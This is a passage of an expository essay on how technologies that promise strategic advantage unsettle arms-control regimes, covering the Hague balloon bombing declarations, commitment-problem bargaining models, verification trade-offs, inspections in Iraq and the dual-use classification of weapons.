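# How technologies that promise one state a strategic advantage disrupt international governance

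## Regimes and how new technology unsettles them

States govern many of their dealings with one another through treaties, international organisations and shared rules, and they base those rules on the technology and balance of power of the time. When a new technology seems to promise one state an advantage, governments may abandon, stretch or evade the existing rules, or refuse to write new ones. In an early case, states meeting at The Hague agreed in a declaration of 29 July 1899 not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons.

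### The balloon declaration

Tsar Nicholas II called the First Hague Peace Conference of 1899. According to Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, his ministers had been looking for a way to avoid buying expensive new artillery, and their discussion grew into a proposal to limit armaments in general. Russia wanted a permanent ban on bombing from the air, and a sub-commission of the conference at first voted for one. A week later Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, asked his colleagues to limit the ban to five years. He said that existing balloons could not be steered and would scatter their small loads like "useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike, so nothing would be lost by banning their use. But a steerable aircraft might decide a battle by striking at the critical point, and spare people elsewhere. Crozier did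 not want to permanently outlaw a weapon that no one had tried. The Russian delegate pressed for ten years, got no support, and accepted five.

Crozier called his argument humanitarian, but Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal study of air warfare, suspected a more practical motive, because the United States government had given the engineer Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine that could carry a man, after one of his steam-driven models flew about three-quarters of a mile in 1896. That motive is an inference, since nobody mentions aeroplanes in the conference minutes. But several delegates said openly that they would accept the ban only while the balloon stayed useless.

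*Declaration (IV,1)*, as the International Committee of the Red Cross prints it, bans the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar ...", and binds its parties only in wars among themselves. The ban ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the Dutch government's official record of the treaty.

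By then some balloons had engines. Alberto Santos-Dumont steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower in 1901, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in 1903. The airship that impressed soldiers was the French Lebaudy, which in 1902 and 1903 covered 60 miles in a single flight at nearly 25 miles an hour. Its successor carried army officers 130 miles and took part in bombing trials. During the Second Hague Conference, in the summer of 1907, news arrived that the French prime minister and war minister had flown around Paris for two hours in the airship *La Patrie* and had decided to attach an airship corps to the forts on the German frontier.

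That conference had to decide whether to renew the ban. Belgium proposed another five years, and Britain moved to extend the term to the end of a Third Peace Conference. The proposal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Hull lists the eight opponents as France, Germany, Russia, Spain, Argentina, Persia, Montenegro and Romania. Japan abstained. Its delegates explained that because the great military powers were not unanimous, Japan would have to keep perfecting air warfare against the states outside the ban, and it saw little use in restricting itself towards the others.

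Royse sorted the votes by air strength. France, the leading air power, was the steadiest opponent of renewing the ban, while most small states, which had no airships and could not afford them, supported it. Britain, whose navy could not stop an enemy overhead, also supported it. The pattern mostly holds, but there are exceptions. Only France and Germany were producing airships in 1907, yet Russia, which had originally proposed the ban, voted against renewal, as did Persia and Montenegro. The United States, where the Wrights had flown, voted for it.

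The new declaration has never expired. It was to run until the close of the Third Peace Conference, which never met because of the same forces that led to the First World War, according to an entry in Oxford Public International Law (2015). Schindler and Toman therefore describe the declaration as "still formally in force today", in a note that the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces under *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. That status means little in practice, because the declaration applies only when every state in the war is a party. The list of parties in Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* includes Britain and the United States but not France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia or Spain. The declaration therefore bound no one in 1914, though on paper it would still prohibit bombing from the air in a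 war between Britain and the United States alone.

### Regimes, advantage and the means of checking

A regime is the set of treaties, organisations, rules and habits by which states govern one subject, such as nuclear arms or the seabed. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard academic definition: "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". A treaty can outlast these expectations and so stop working as a restraint. The text of 1907 survived, but no government could expect France or Germany to abstain from bombing, and none planned as if they would. Disruption here means that a regime no longer governs how states behave, whether or not its text stays in force.

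It is hard to say how much the first declaration had ever restrained states. Russia and Japan were both parties to it when they went to war in 1904, and neither bombed the other from the air. Their compliance is weak evidence of restraint, however, because neither had a practical way to break the rule. Both had only unpowered balloons, which they used on tethers for observation, and Royse points out that a free balloon sent over enemy lines would almost certainly have ended up in enemy hands.

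By 1907, the airship had raised the prospect of a strategic advantage, meaning a gain in military or economic power over rivals large enough to change what a state can demand or refuse. Britain could refuse many demands because an invader had to get past its fleet. An airship that could fly over the fleet threatened that position, even if it never dropped a bomb.

When the delegates voted, the advantage was still only expected, because no powered aircraft had fought in a war. They had speed records, a few trials and many forecasts, some of them wild. Hull reports predictions that the air would be as full of airships within four or five years as the streets were of automobiles, that national boundaries would vanish, and that every existing armament would become obsolete. Belief in a future advantage can be enough to wreck an agreement, years before results such as battles won or markets taken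 show whether the belief was right. Expectations can also lead a state to seek a ban. Russia's own airship project had failed before 1899 while attempts elsewhere were succeeding, and Royse thinks this helps to explain why Russia asked for one.

How long a lead will last matters as much as its size. France was ahead in June 1907, but Germany was catching up fast, and other countries were buying or copying French and German models. A government that expects to lose its lead within a few years has some reason to trade it for limits on everyone while it can, but also a reason to use the lead before it disappears. If the lead looks lasting, the government has less incentive to bargain, and the weaker side has reason to doubt any bargain, because a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

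Aircraft were also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. In an introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the United States Navy imagined all nations sinking every warship in the Atlantic. The country with the largest merchant fleet could then fit guns and torpedo tubes to its cargo ships and take command of the seas, and the country with the largest commercial air fleet could do the same in the air. Abolishing a weapon would only shift the advantage to the country with the most civilian equivalents. When Royse measured air strength in 1907, he counted private airships, factories and trained civilians as well as the army's machines.

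This makes verification, the gathering and judging of evidence that a state is keeping an agreement, harder. The balloon declarations needed almost no verification because they banned bombing from the air rather than the possession of airships, and any bombing of a city would be obvious. But they gave no warning. A party could build airships, station them near a border and practise bombing without breaching the declarations. Its breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a usable advantage after it starts to cheat or withdraws, was the length of the flight. A ban on possession can lengthen breakout time because a cheat must first build the weapon, but verifying such a ban requires inspections of airship sheds.

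States do not always think monitoring is worthwhile. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) attributes this difference to governments' belief that chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield. On this account, states demand more verification when cheating would bring a greater advantage, so the technologies that most need inspection are also those whose owners have the most to hide.

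### Power at the founding

Rules tend to suit the states that were strong when governments wrote them. In 1856 Britain and France, the great naval powers, condemned privateering, the licensing of private ships to seize enemy merchantmen, as unfit for civilised peoples. The United States, which counted on privateers to supplement its small navy, refused to sign the Declaration of Paris, which banned the practice, unless the others also made all private property at sea immune from capture. President Pierce complained that the rule would add to the aggressive capacity of the strong and reduce the defences of everyone else. The leading power can oppose an invention for the same reason. In 1804 Britain hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to attack ships with underwater bombs. He blew up a brig to show that they worked, but Earl St Vincent mocked the prime minister for encouraging "a mode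 of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar six days after the demonstration, and Britain stopped paying for Fulton's work.

A limit on warships achieves little if the state with the largest navy stays out, so that state can set its terms for joining. A weaker state may sign anyway, because a partial limit on a strong neighbour is better than none.

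Scholars disagree about how much of a regime should survive a shift in power. According to E-International Relations, Susan Strange and John Mearsheimer see regimes as by-products of power that change with it. Krasner treats regimes as a distinct factor between basic forces, such as geopolitics, population and technology, and the behaviour of states. His companion essay, *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982), compares power and the international environment to tectonic plates. The rules may fit the distribution of power at first, but they can lag behind as it changes, so the two no longer match. Regimes can also influence the underlying forces.

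The evidence on biological weapons supports Krasner's argument that regimes can outlast the conditions that produced them. The Soviet Union broke the convention on a large scale, yet Trager observes that only Syria has recently claimed to possess such weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He concludes that the ban has probably reduced their effect on world affairs, though nobody can know what states would have built without it. Still, this lag gives limited protection. Krasner also argues that international institutions are "less constraining and more malleable" than domestic ones, because the habits and vested interests that keep domestic institutions in place are weaker between states. A government whose interests no longer fit a rule has several ways to avoid it.

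### Routes of disruption

- Refusal to join: not one power had ratified the 1923 Hague rules on air warfare when Royse wrote five years later.
- Lapse: the first balloon declaration ran out in 1905, two years before the conference that voted on a successor.
- Reinterpretation: in 2020 the United States began to treat large but slow drones as a less restricted class under an international arrangement on missile exports.
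- Evasion through an uncovered technology: the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's heavy guns but left out rockets, which the German army began to develop in the early 1930s.
- Secret cheating: the Soviet Union made biological weapons while it was a party to the convention against them.
- Withdrawal: the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 in order to build defences that the treaty forbade.
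- Replacement by a smaller club: after the plan for United Nations control of atomic energy failed, governments settled on a treaty that recognises five nuclear-armed states and asks the rest to abstain.

A regime can be unsettled in more than one of these ways. The ban on air bombing lapsed, and the leading air powers declined to join the new one offered at the 1907 conference. States can also leave a regime without breaking its rules. France broke no promise by staying out of the new ban, and a treaty that allows withdrawal also allows it for a state with a new weapon.

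### Four explanations

There are competing explanations for why the hold fails, and the balloon declaration gives some support to each. Royse attributes the failure to temptation. He argues that no state in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and by 1907 France had a weapon that looked effective. Others would point to the difficulty of checking compliance. In April 1907 a questioner in the House of Commons was already asking the prime minister about the "difficulty of enforcement of any new agreement" (Hansard 1907). Even a government that preferred a ban could fear being the only one to keep it.

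A third explanation is political. France was planning its airships for the German frontier, and two states that expect to fight each other will struggle to agree about any weapon, even one that is easy to count. Another possible explanation is poor drafting. The first declaration expired on a fixed date, regardless of how aircraft had developed, and had no procedure for revision. Either declaration would stop applying as soon as a state that was not a party to it joined the war, and the second was set to last until a meeting that never took place.

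When a promising technology unsettles a regime, the remedy depends on whether the cause is temptation, the difficulty of checking compliance, political hostility or poor design. Inspectors can reassure a government that fears being cheated, but they can't persuade one that openly prefers the weapon to give it up. A clause for regular revision might have kept the ban up to date as airships developed, but only if France and Germany wanted a ban at all.

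## The view that advantage defeats restraint

One school of thought treats the leading air powers' refusal in 1907 to renew the balloon ban as typical. On this view, states limit only technologies they expect to gain little from, and a rule against a useful technology lasts only until someone works out how to use it.

### Orders that lag behind power

Gilpin (1981) makes the broadest version of the argument in *War and Change in World Politics*. He assumes that states act as if they weigh costs against benefits. An international order is stable when no state thinks it would gain, on balance, from trying to change it. A state that expects a net gain will push for change until the costs of going further equal the benefits.

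Gilpin argues that rules lag behind power because power grows at different rates in different countries. A gap then opens between what a rising state can do and what the international order allows it to do. He argues that states have mostly closed this gap through what he calls hegemonic war, a war that decides which states will govern the system, though he accepts that they could close it peacefully. The peace settlement then fits the new distribution of power, and the cycle starts again.

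New weapons open such gaps because they seldom help everyone equally. Bronze was expensive, so rich Bronze Age societies could hold off poorer neighbours who could not afford to arm many men with it. Cheap iron removed that protection and shifted power to peoples such as the Hittites and the Assyrians. Artillery, by contrast, favoured richer societies. For some 1,300 years the mounted archers of the Asian steppe had the upper hand over wealthier farming societies more often than not, but they lost it to artillery, which a herding economy could not produce. A state that gains an advantage from an innovation has less reason to respect rules that others wrote before the innovation appeared.

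Gilpin says that his framework, which deals with whole international orders over decades or centuries, can't be used to predict which treaty will fail or when. It does suggest why a well-drafted treaty might come under strain even if nobody has cheated.

### The arms control paradox

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the American government, described an "arms control paradox" in *House of Cards* (1992). The states that need limits on weapons are those that might fight each other, but they are also the ones that most want the weapons. If their relations improve, they can agree easily, but by then the agreement matters much less. Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, 2020). He thought the underlying problem was hostility between states. Technology matters because hostile states care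 about any advantage that one of them might gain.

He had been more cautious a few years earlier. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, a study for the Naval War College, Gray (1989) placed himself among those who find arms control "modestly unhelpful", but he admitted that his side had a problem of evidence. The United States then had 12,000 to 13,000 strategic nuclear warheads and could absorb the effects of a bad treaty, so the treaties' small impact might reflect the size of the arsenals and their owners' ambitions more than arms control itself.

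*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) takes its title from Gray's subtitle and applies Gray's argument to China and Russia. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that American negotiators wrongly assume both rivals share their wish for stability. In his view, stability preserves an order that the United States likes and that China and Russia want to replace. He thinks their military build-ups are meant to replace it, so he sees no reason why they would bargain them away. He favours talking to both governments, but not negotiating limits with them. The newest restatement, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), makes a similar case from a century of treaties. In the foreword, Keith Payne mocks the idea that hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

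These writers all belong to one school, so their agreement is a shared judgment rather than a set of independent findings. Gray and Payne founded the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg is its vice president, and it published Dodge's study.

They do have some striking evidence. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". Gray offered a partial explanation in a 1982 essay, which the institute reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026). He argued that Soviet arms programmes followed five-year plans and responded much more to the overall level of American defence effort than to any one American weapon. If he was right, giving up a single weapon would not have led to much Soviet restraint.

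Proponents of this view have a favourite example in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Gray thought the treaty served Moscow by preventing a contest in high technology. Trachtenberg likewise says the Soviet aim was "to stem American technological progress in areas where the Soviets were lacking". This account of Moscow's motives fits the view well, since the side that was behind wanted the limit.

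The American side is harder for this view to explain. The United States, which these writers regard as the technical leader, accepted a limit on its own lead and kept to it for thirty years. Trachtenberg attributes this to American officials' mistaken belief that Soviet leaders shared their ideas about deterrence. Perhaps the belief was mistaken. But if we count a leader's restraint as an error, we can reconcile the view with almost any treaty, and it becomes advice about what states should do instead of an account of what they do. The case would fit the view better if American officials had expected little from the defences they gave up.

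### Why a bargain can fail

Wars and arms races waste money and lives, so there should be a deal that leaves both sides better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how two governments can fail to reach such a deal even if they agree about who is stronger, understand each other's motives perfectly and would both rather avoid a fight.

In his model, two states divide something they both value, in every period, forever. One state is rising and the other is declining. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner decides every division from then on. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is always a permanent split that both would prefer to war.

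The commitment problem can prevent a peaceful settlement because nobody can enforce a permanent split. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand the most its rival would concede to avoid a fight. The declining state expects this, and although the rising state can offer it everything in dispute today, it cannot bind itself to demand less later. If today's offer is too small to make up for the later losses, the declining state does better to fight while it is still strong.

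Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and the efforts of politicians to put a policy beyond their opponents' reach. Four conditions produce it:

- The parties cannot commit themselves to future divisions.
- Each can use its power to lock in an expected share.
- Doing so destroys some of what they are dividing.
- The share that each could lock in changes over time.

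A bargain fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could have secured by acting alone.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period and both states value next period's prize at 0.9 of this period's (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 10. Each side loses 0.1 per period if they fight, or 1 in total. The declining state would win 60% of the time if it fought now. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this period. From the next period on, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is its new chance of winning minus the 0.1 lost to conflict. Those later shares are together worth nine times a single period's share.

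- Act now: 0.60 × 10 − 1 = 5.0
- Wait, and fall to 55%: 1 + 9 × (0.55 − 0.10) = 5.05
- Wait, and fall to 30%: 1 + 9 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 2.8

Waiting is barely better with the small decline but much worse with the large one, and no promise from the rising state can fix the second case.

The margin in the first case is thin, since a fall to 54% would be enough to make acting the better choice. It is thin because Fearon lets the rising state set the terms and so keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it has to leave its rival only what the rival could win by force. Waiting is then worth up to 6.85 after a fall to 55%, compared with 5.0 from acting at once, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. After a fall to 30%, waiting is worth at most 4.6, so acting is still better. In Powell's terms, the shift in power is worth 2.4, more than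 the surplus of 2.0. The result for small shifts therefore depends on who sets the terms, but a large, fast shift prevents a deal in either case.

A government can "act" without going to war, by quitting a regime and deploying the weapon, building the defence or claiming the resource before its rivals can. It then faces sanctions, rearmament by others and the loss of inspections, rather than the loss of soldiers and cities. The analogy is weak in one respect, because war in the model ends the contest for ever, whereas a state that leaves a treaty may find in five years that everyone has the same weapon. The argument therefore applies best when leaving early secures something that rivals cannot easily undo.

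Scholars disagree about how often this happens. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not produce the war on its own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligent AI.

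The model also contains an argument for arms control, which writers like Trachtenberg tend to leave out. A rising state may want to limit the sources of its own new strength, because doing so could save it from attack. Fearon compares this to an old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. Such a limit helps only if the rivals can verify it, which is why critics of the view that advantage defeats restraint think verification matters more than the temptation to seek an advantage.

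Agreement is also easier when power shifts gradually. Powell studies bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a strategic piece of land. If each concession only slightly changes the odds of winning a war, states can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. Bargaining is sure to break down only when a single concession changes those odds sharply, by at least 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. A treaty limiting a weapon is also a bargain over a source of power, so a technology that improves in small steps should be easier to govern than one that arrives all at once.

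### HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, when most earlier battleships had four heavy guns, and its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots. *Dreadnought* made every older battleship less valuable, and Britain had more of those than any other state. A rival that could not match the old fleet could now compete with Britain almost equally in building the new type of ship.

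Britain, the leading naval power, had the most to lose from battleships armed entirely with big guns, but it still had reason to build one first. The American and Japanese navies were already working on such ships, and no other navy could credibly have promised to leave the design alone. If Britain had held back, it might have ended up with the world's largest collection of obsolete ships. This makes it a good case for the view that advantage defeats restraint.

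Germany soon built a comparable ship and challenged British superiority (Gilli and Gilli, 2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*). The ranking of navies, which had looked settled, was open again, but Britain still had the larger battle fleet when war came in 1914. The race also does not explain the war by itself. Gray, a critic of arms control, called it a myth that the arms competition had made the war inevitable.

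The new ships did not dominate for long either. In a paper for the US State Department, Ford (2020) points out that ironclads had made the great wooden warships death traps, and that within a human lifetime aircraft and submarines had ended the awe that dreadnoughts inspired.

### How fast an advantage spreads

Germany's quick response to the *Dreadnought* suggests an objection to this view. If rivals will soon copy a technology, the leading state may find it worthwhile to trade its lead for limits on everyone. International relations scholars long tended to assume that copying was easy, because latecomers could use the leader's research for free.

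The political scientist Michael Horowitz replies that adopting an innovation takes money and disrupts the armed forces. A state may buy new equipment but fail to reorganise its forces around it. Gilpin had noticed both obstacles. Feudal lords and city-states could not pay for artillery, standing armies and sailing fleets on the scale that large territorial states could. Privileged elites in early modern Europe and Japan resisted arming the lower classes, regardless of the military benefit.

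Gilli and Gilli go further and argue that imitation has become harder over time because weapons have grown more complex. Imperial Germany could match the best battleship of its day, but a century later China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. In a follow-up article for The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter such as the F-35, which has only one engine. Spies can steal drawings, but much of the skill involved is held only by the people who do the work. In War on the Rocks, they cite Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors, who say that knowledge can hardly be stolen if it cannot be written down.

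Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agreed with them but raised some doubts in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Governments restrict exports of advanced technology, which they would hardly need to do if the technical barriers were high enough. Great powers also sell advanced weapons, so buyers don't need to copy them. Horowitz also joined the argument in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

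How long a lead lasts depends largely on the technology. A stealth fighter has thousands of parts that all have to work, so a lead in building one can last for decades. Other weapons are cheap and spread easily. In its 2017 National Security Strategy, which Ford quotes, the American government complained about "the spread of accurate and inexpensive weapons" that let weaker opponents harm the United States.

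Slow spread less clearly helps the case against restraint. In the bargaining model, a lasting lead resembles the fall from 60% to 55%, because the leader loses little by waiting and a deal remains possible, even if the leader is in no hurry to make one. Rapid copying resembles the fall to 30%. The lead is worth less in total, but the leader has a strong reason to use it at once. A defender of the view can therefore explain why a state broke a limit whether its lead was long or short, which makes the view hard to refute. The view gives a clear reason to expect restraint only when rivals copy the technology so quickly that going first gains almost nothing.

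### What the view predicts

The view is most useful when it risks being wrong. It implies several things that a historian could check:

- States should agree to ban a weapon before anyone knows how to use it, or after it has disappointed them.
- Leaders should oppose limits and laggards should propose them, much as they did over airships in 1907.
- A regime should weaken soon after trials or battles show that the technology works, even if political relations have not changed.
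- Better inspections and clauses for revision should make little difference to a state that wants the weapon.
- A leader that does accept a limit should either expect little from the technology or receive something of similar value in return.

The strongest evidence against the view would be a case in which a government led in a technology, expected a great deal from it, faced a serious rival, and still accepted a limit and observed it for years.

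Any test of the view that advantage defeats restraint has to start from what governments expected to gain from a weapon when they signed the treaty banning it. Cabinet papers, budgets and secret research programmes are better evidence of this than the treaty's fate, because they can show how much a government hoped to gain before anyone knew whether the treaty would hold. Judging a weapon's value by whether its ban lasted assumes the view being tested.

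## The view that verification is the obstacle

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet rivals rarely agree to limits that would save them both money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the lure of the weapons doesn't explain this, because even a state strongly tempted to arm can do better under a limit, as long as its rival can tell whether it is complying. But inspection good enough to reassure one side may endanger the other.

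### When a state would keep a limit

Coe and Vaynman's model resembles Fearon's, except that their rising state, B, gets stronger only if it chooses to arm, while Fearon's gets stronger whatever it does. B can therefore make a deal in which it doesn't arm and state A concedes a larger share than B would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the concessions stop and the two go back to having no deal, which may mean an arms race or a war.

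Suppose that B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the discount factor, as in Fearon's model.
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt.
- k is what an attempt costs B.
- W is what B could get from a conflict once it has the new weapon.
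- V is what B gets if A catches it and ends the deal.
- S is the surplus from the deal: everything the two states have to divide, minus what they would get between them if it collapsed.

W, V and S are totals over all future periods.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k now and has a chance λ of giving B the value W from the next period instead of V. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, because A would rather end the deal than give away more. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ(1 − λ).

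For example, take δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 1.5, V = 3.5 and τ = 0.1. The left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.28 × 1.5 = 0.378.

- With W = 5, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.17, and the deal holds.
- With W = 8, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.18 × 4.5 = 0.71, and the deal fails.

Better intelligence could make the second deal viable, but A's chance of detecting an attempt would have to rise from 10% to about 41%. The example uses illustrative numbers and holds V and S fixed while W changes. In the full model, V and S can change with W, because what the two states get without a deal depends partly on what B could gain by arming. Allowing for that could change even the first result, so the example shows only the direction in which a larger temptation or better detection changes the prospects for a deal.

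Under this condition, a state with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer monitoring than one with little nuclear experience, because a secret weapons program there would succeed sooner. A ban on all nuclear weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. If a weapon is large and slow to build, verification may not require inspectors, as with the limits on battleships between the world wars.

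### What inspectors can learn

If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B can let inspectors in. Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn where B keeps its other weapons, how well its troops are supplied, or how to bomb the base they are visiting. A might then do better by attacking B, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. B has to be open enough for A to trust it, but not so open that A is tempted to take advantage. If A needs more openness than B can safely allow, no deal is possible. This is another commitment problem, but here the inspecting state is the one that cannot credibly promise not to take advantage.

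The trade-off is worse for some activities than for others. A country makes the nuclear material for a bomb in a few large plants, which civilian firms may run. It could then turn the material into a weapon at any of many military bases and pass off the tests as ordinary work with explosives. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors on those bases could have gathered information for choosing bombing targets.

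### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It sent inspectors and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. It hoped to restart the programmes after the sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

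American intelligence could not have checked Iraq's compliance from outside. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. It still had the scientists to restart both programmes.

Thorough inspections could have settled the question, but they would have exposed the arrangements that kept Saddam alive. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Organisation, which had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman report that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved a palace or a security site.

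Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, offers a different explanation. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but came to believe that compliance would never achieve this. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq generally admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it expected new revelations to bring more punishment. When it handed over boxes of documents after Kamil's defection, the United States and others concluded that Iraq had been deceiving them successfully and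 probably still was.

By 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, was saying openly that compliance on weapons would not be enough to end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with the inspectors.

The chapter accepts that fear for the regime's security mattered, but mainly in the later 1990s. That timing fits the evidence better than the trade-off alone does. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons work, which looks more like hiding past misdeeds than protecting Saddam's life. Coe and Vaynman are too confident in saying that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. Iraq had little to gain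 from full inspections if the sanctions were going to stay anyway, and in the model's terms A was not offering B a reward.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The trade-off should depend partly on the technology. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman suggested that states would find it easier to limit warships than cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) turned this idea into a general scheme that measures two properties of a technology. They point out that the dual-use label alone can't explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others, because almost every technology is dual-use to some degree.

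Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, how states deploy the technology and how quickly a civilian version could be converted. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a satellite with a net for clearing debris looks much like one for catching other satellites. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

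Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. It depends on the range of tasks the technology performs and on how cheap it is to adopt. Wide use increases the damage an inspection could do. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't building armed drones might also learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war, or how its commercial models are powered. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are separate from most other military and economic activity.

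Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both properties and looked at what happened when states tried to agree on limits.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Space technology to 1970; long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements in both cases |
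| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements in three cases, with a narrow scope or close inspection |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones | One agreement, without effective verification |

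Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the worst group, which they call the "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Inspectors would have to look closely at all of them, and in doing so could learn a great deal about other things.

Nuclear technology shows why inspections are easier to accept when a technology has narrow uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use those inspectors to steal the nuclear industry's secrets. They mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

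### The missile freeze

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. In the 1970s the two governments agreed to limit their missile launchers without inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe think the main change was in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but could not easily tell the civilian programme from the military one, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos. Its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could tell the missiles and space rockets apart.

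In the appendix to an earlier article, Vaynman and Coe instead attribute the later success to better spy satellites, which let each side watch the other without inspectors. The satellites could see launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The two explanations are compatible, but a single failure followed by a single success can't show how much each factor mattered. The balance of weapons also changed between the two deals. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s the two were roughly equal. That alone might explain why Moscow refused the first deal and accepted the second. The United States also objected to inspections, and a senior American official later said that the idea was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

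### Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons

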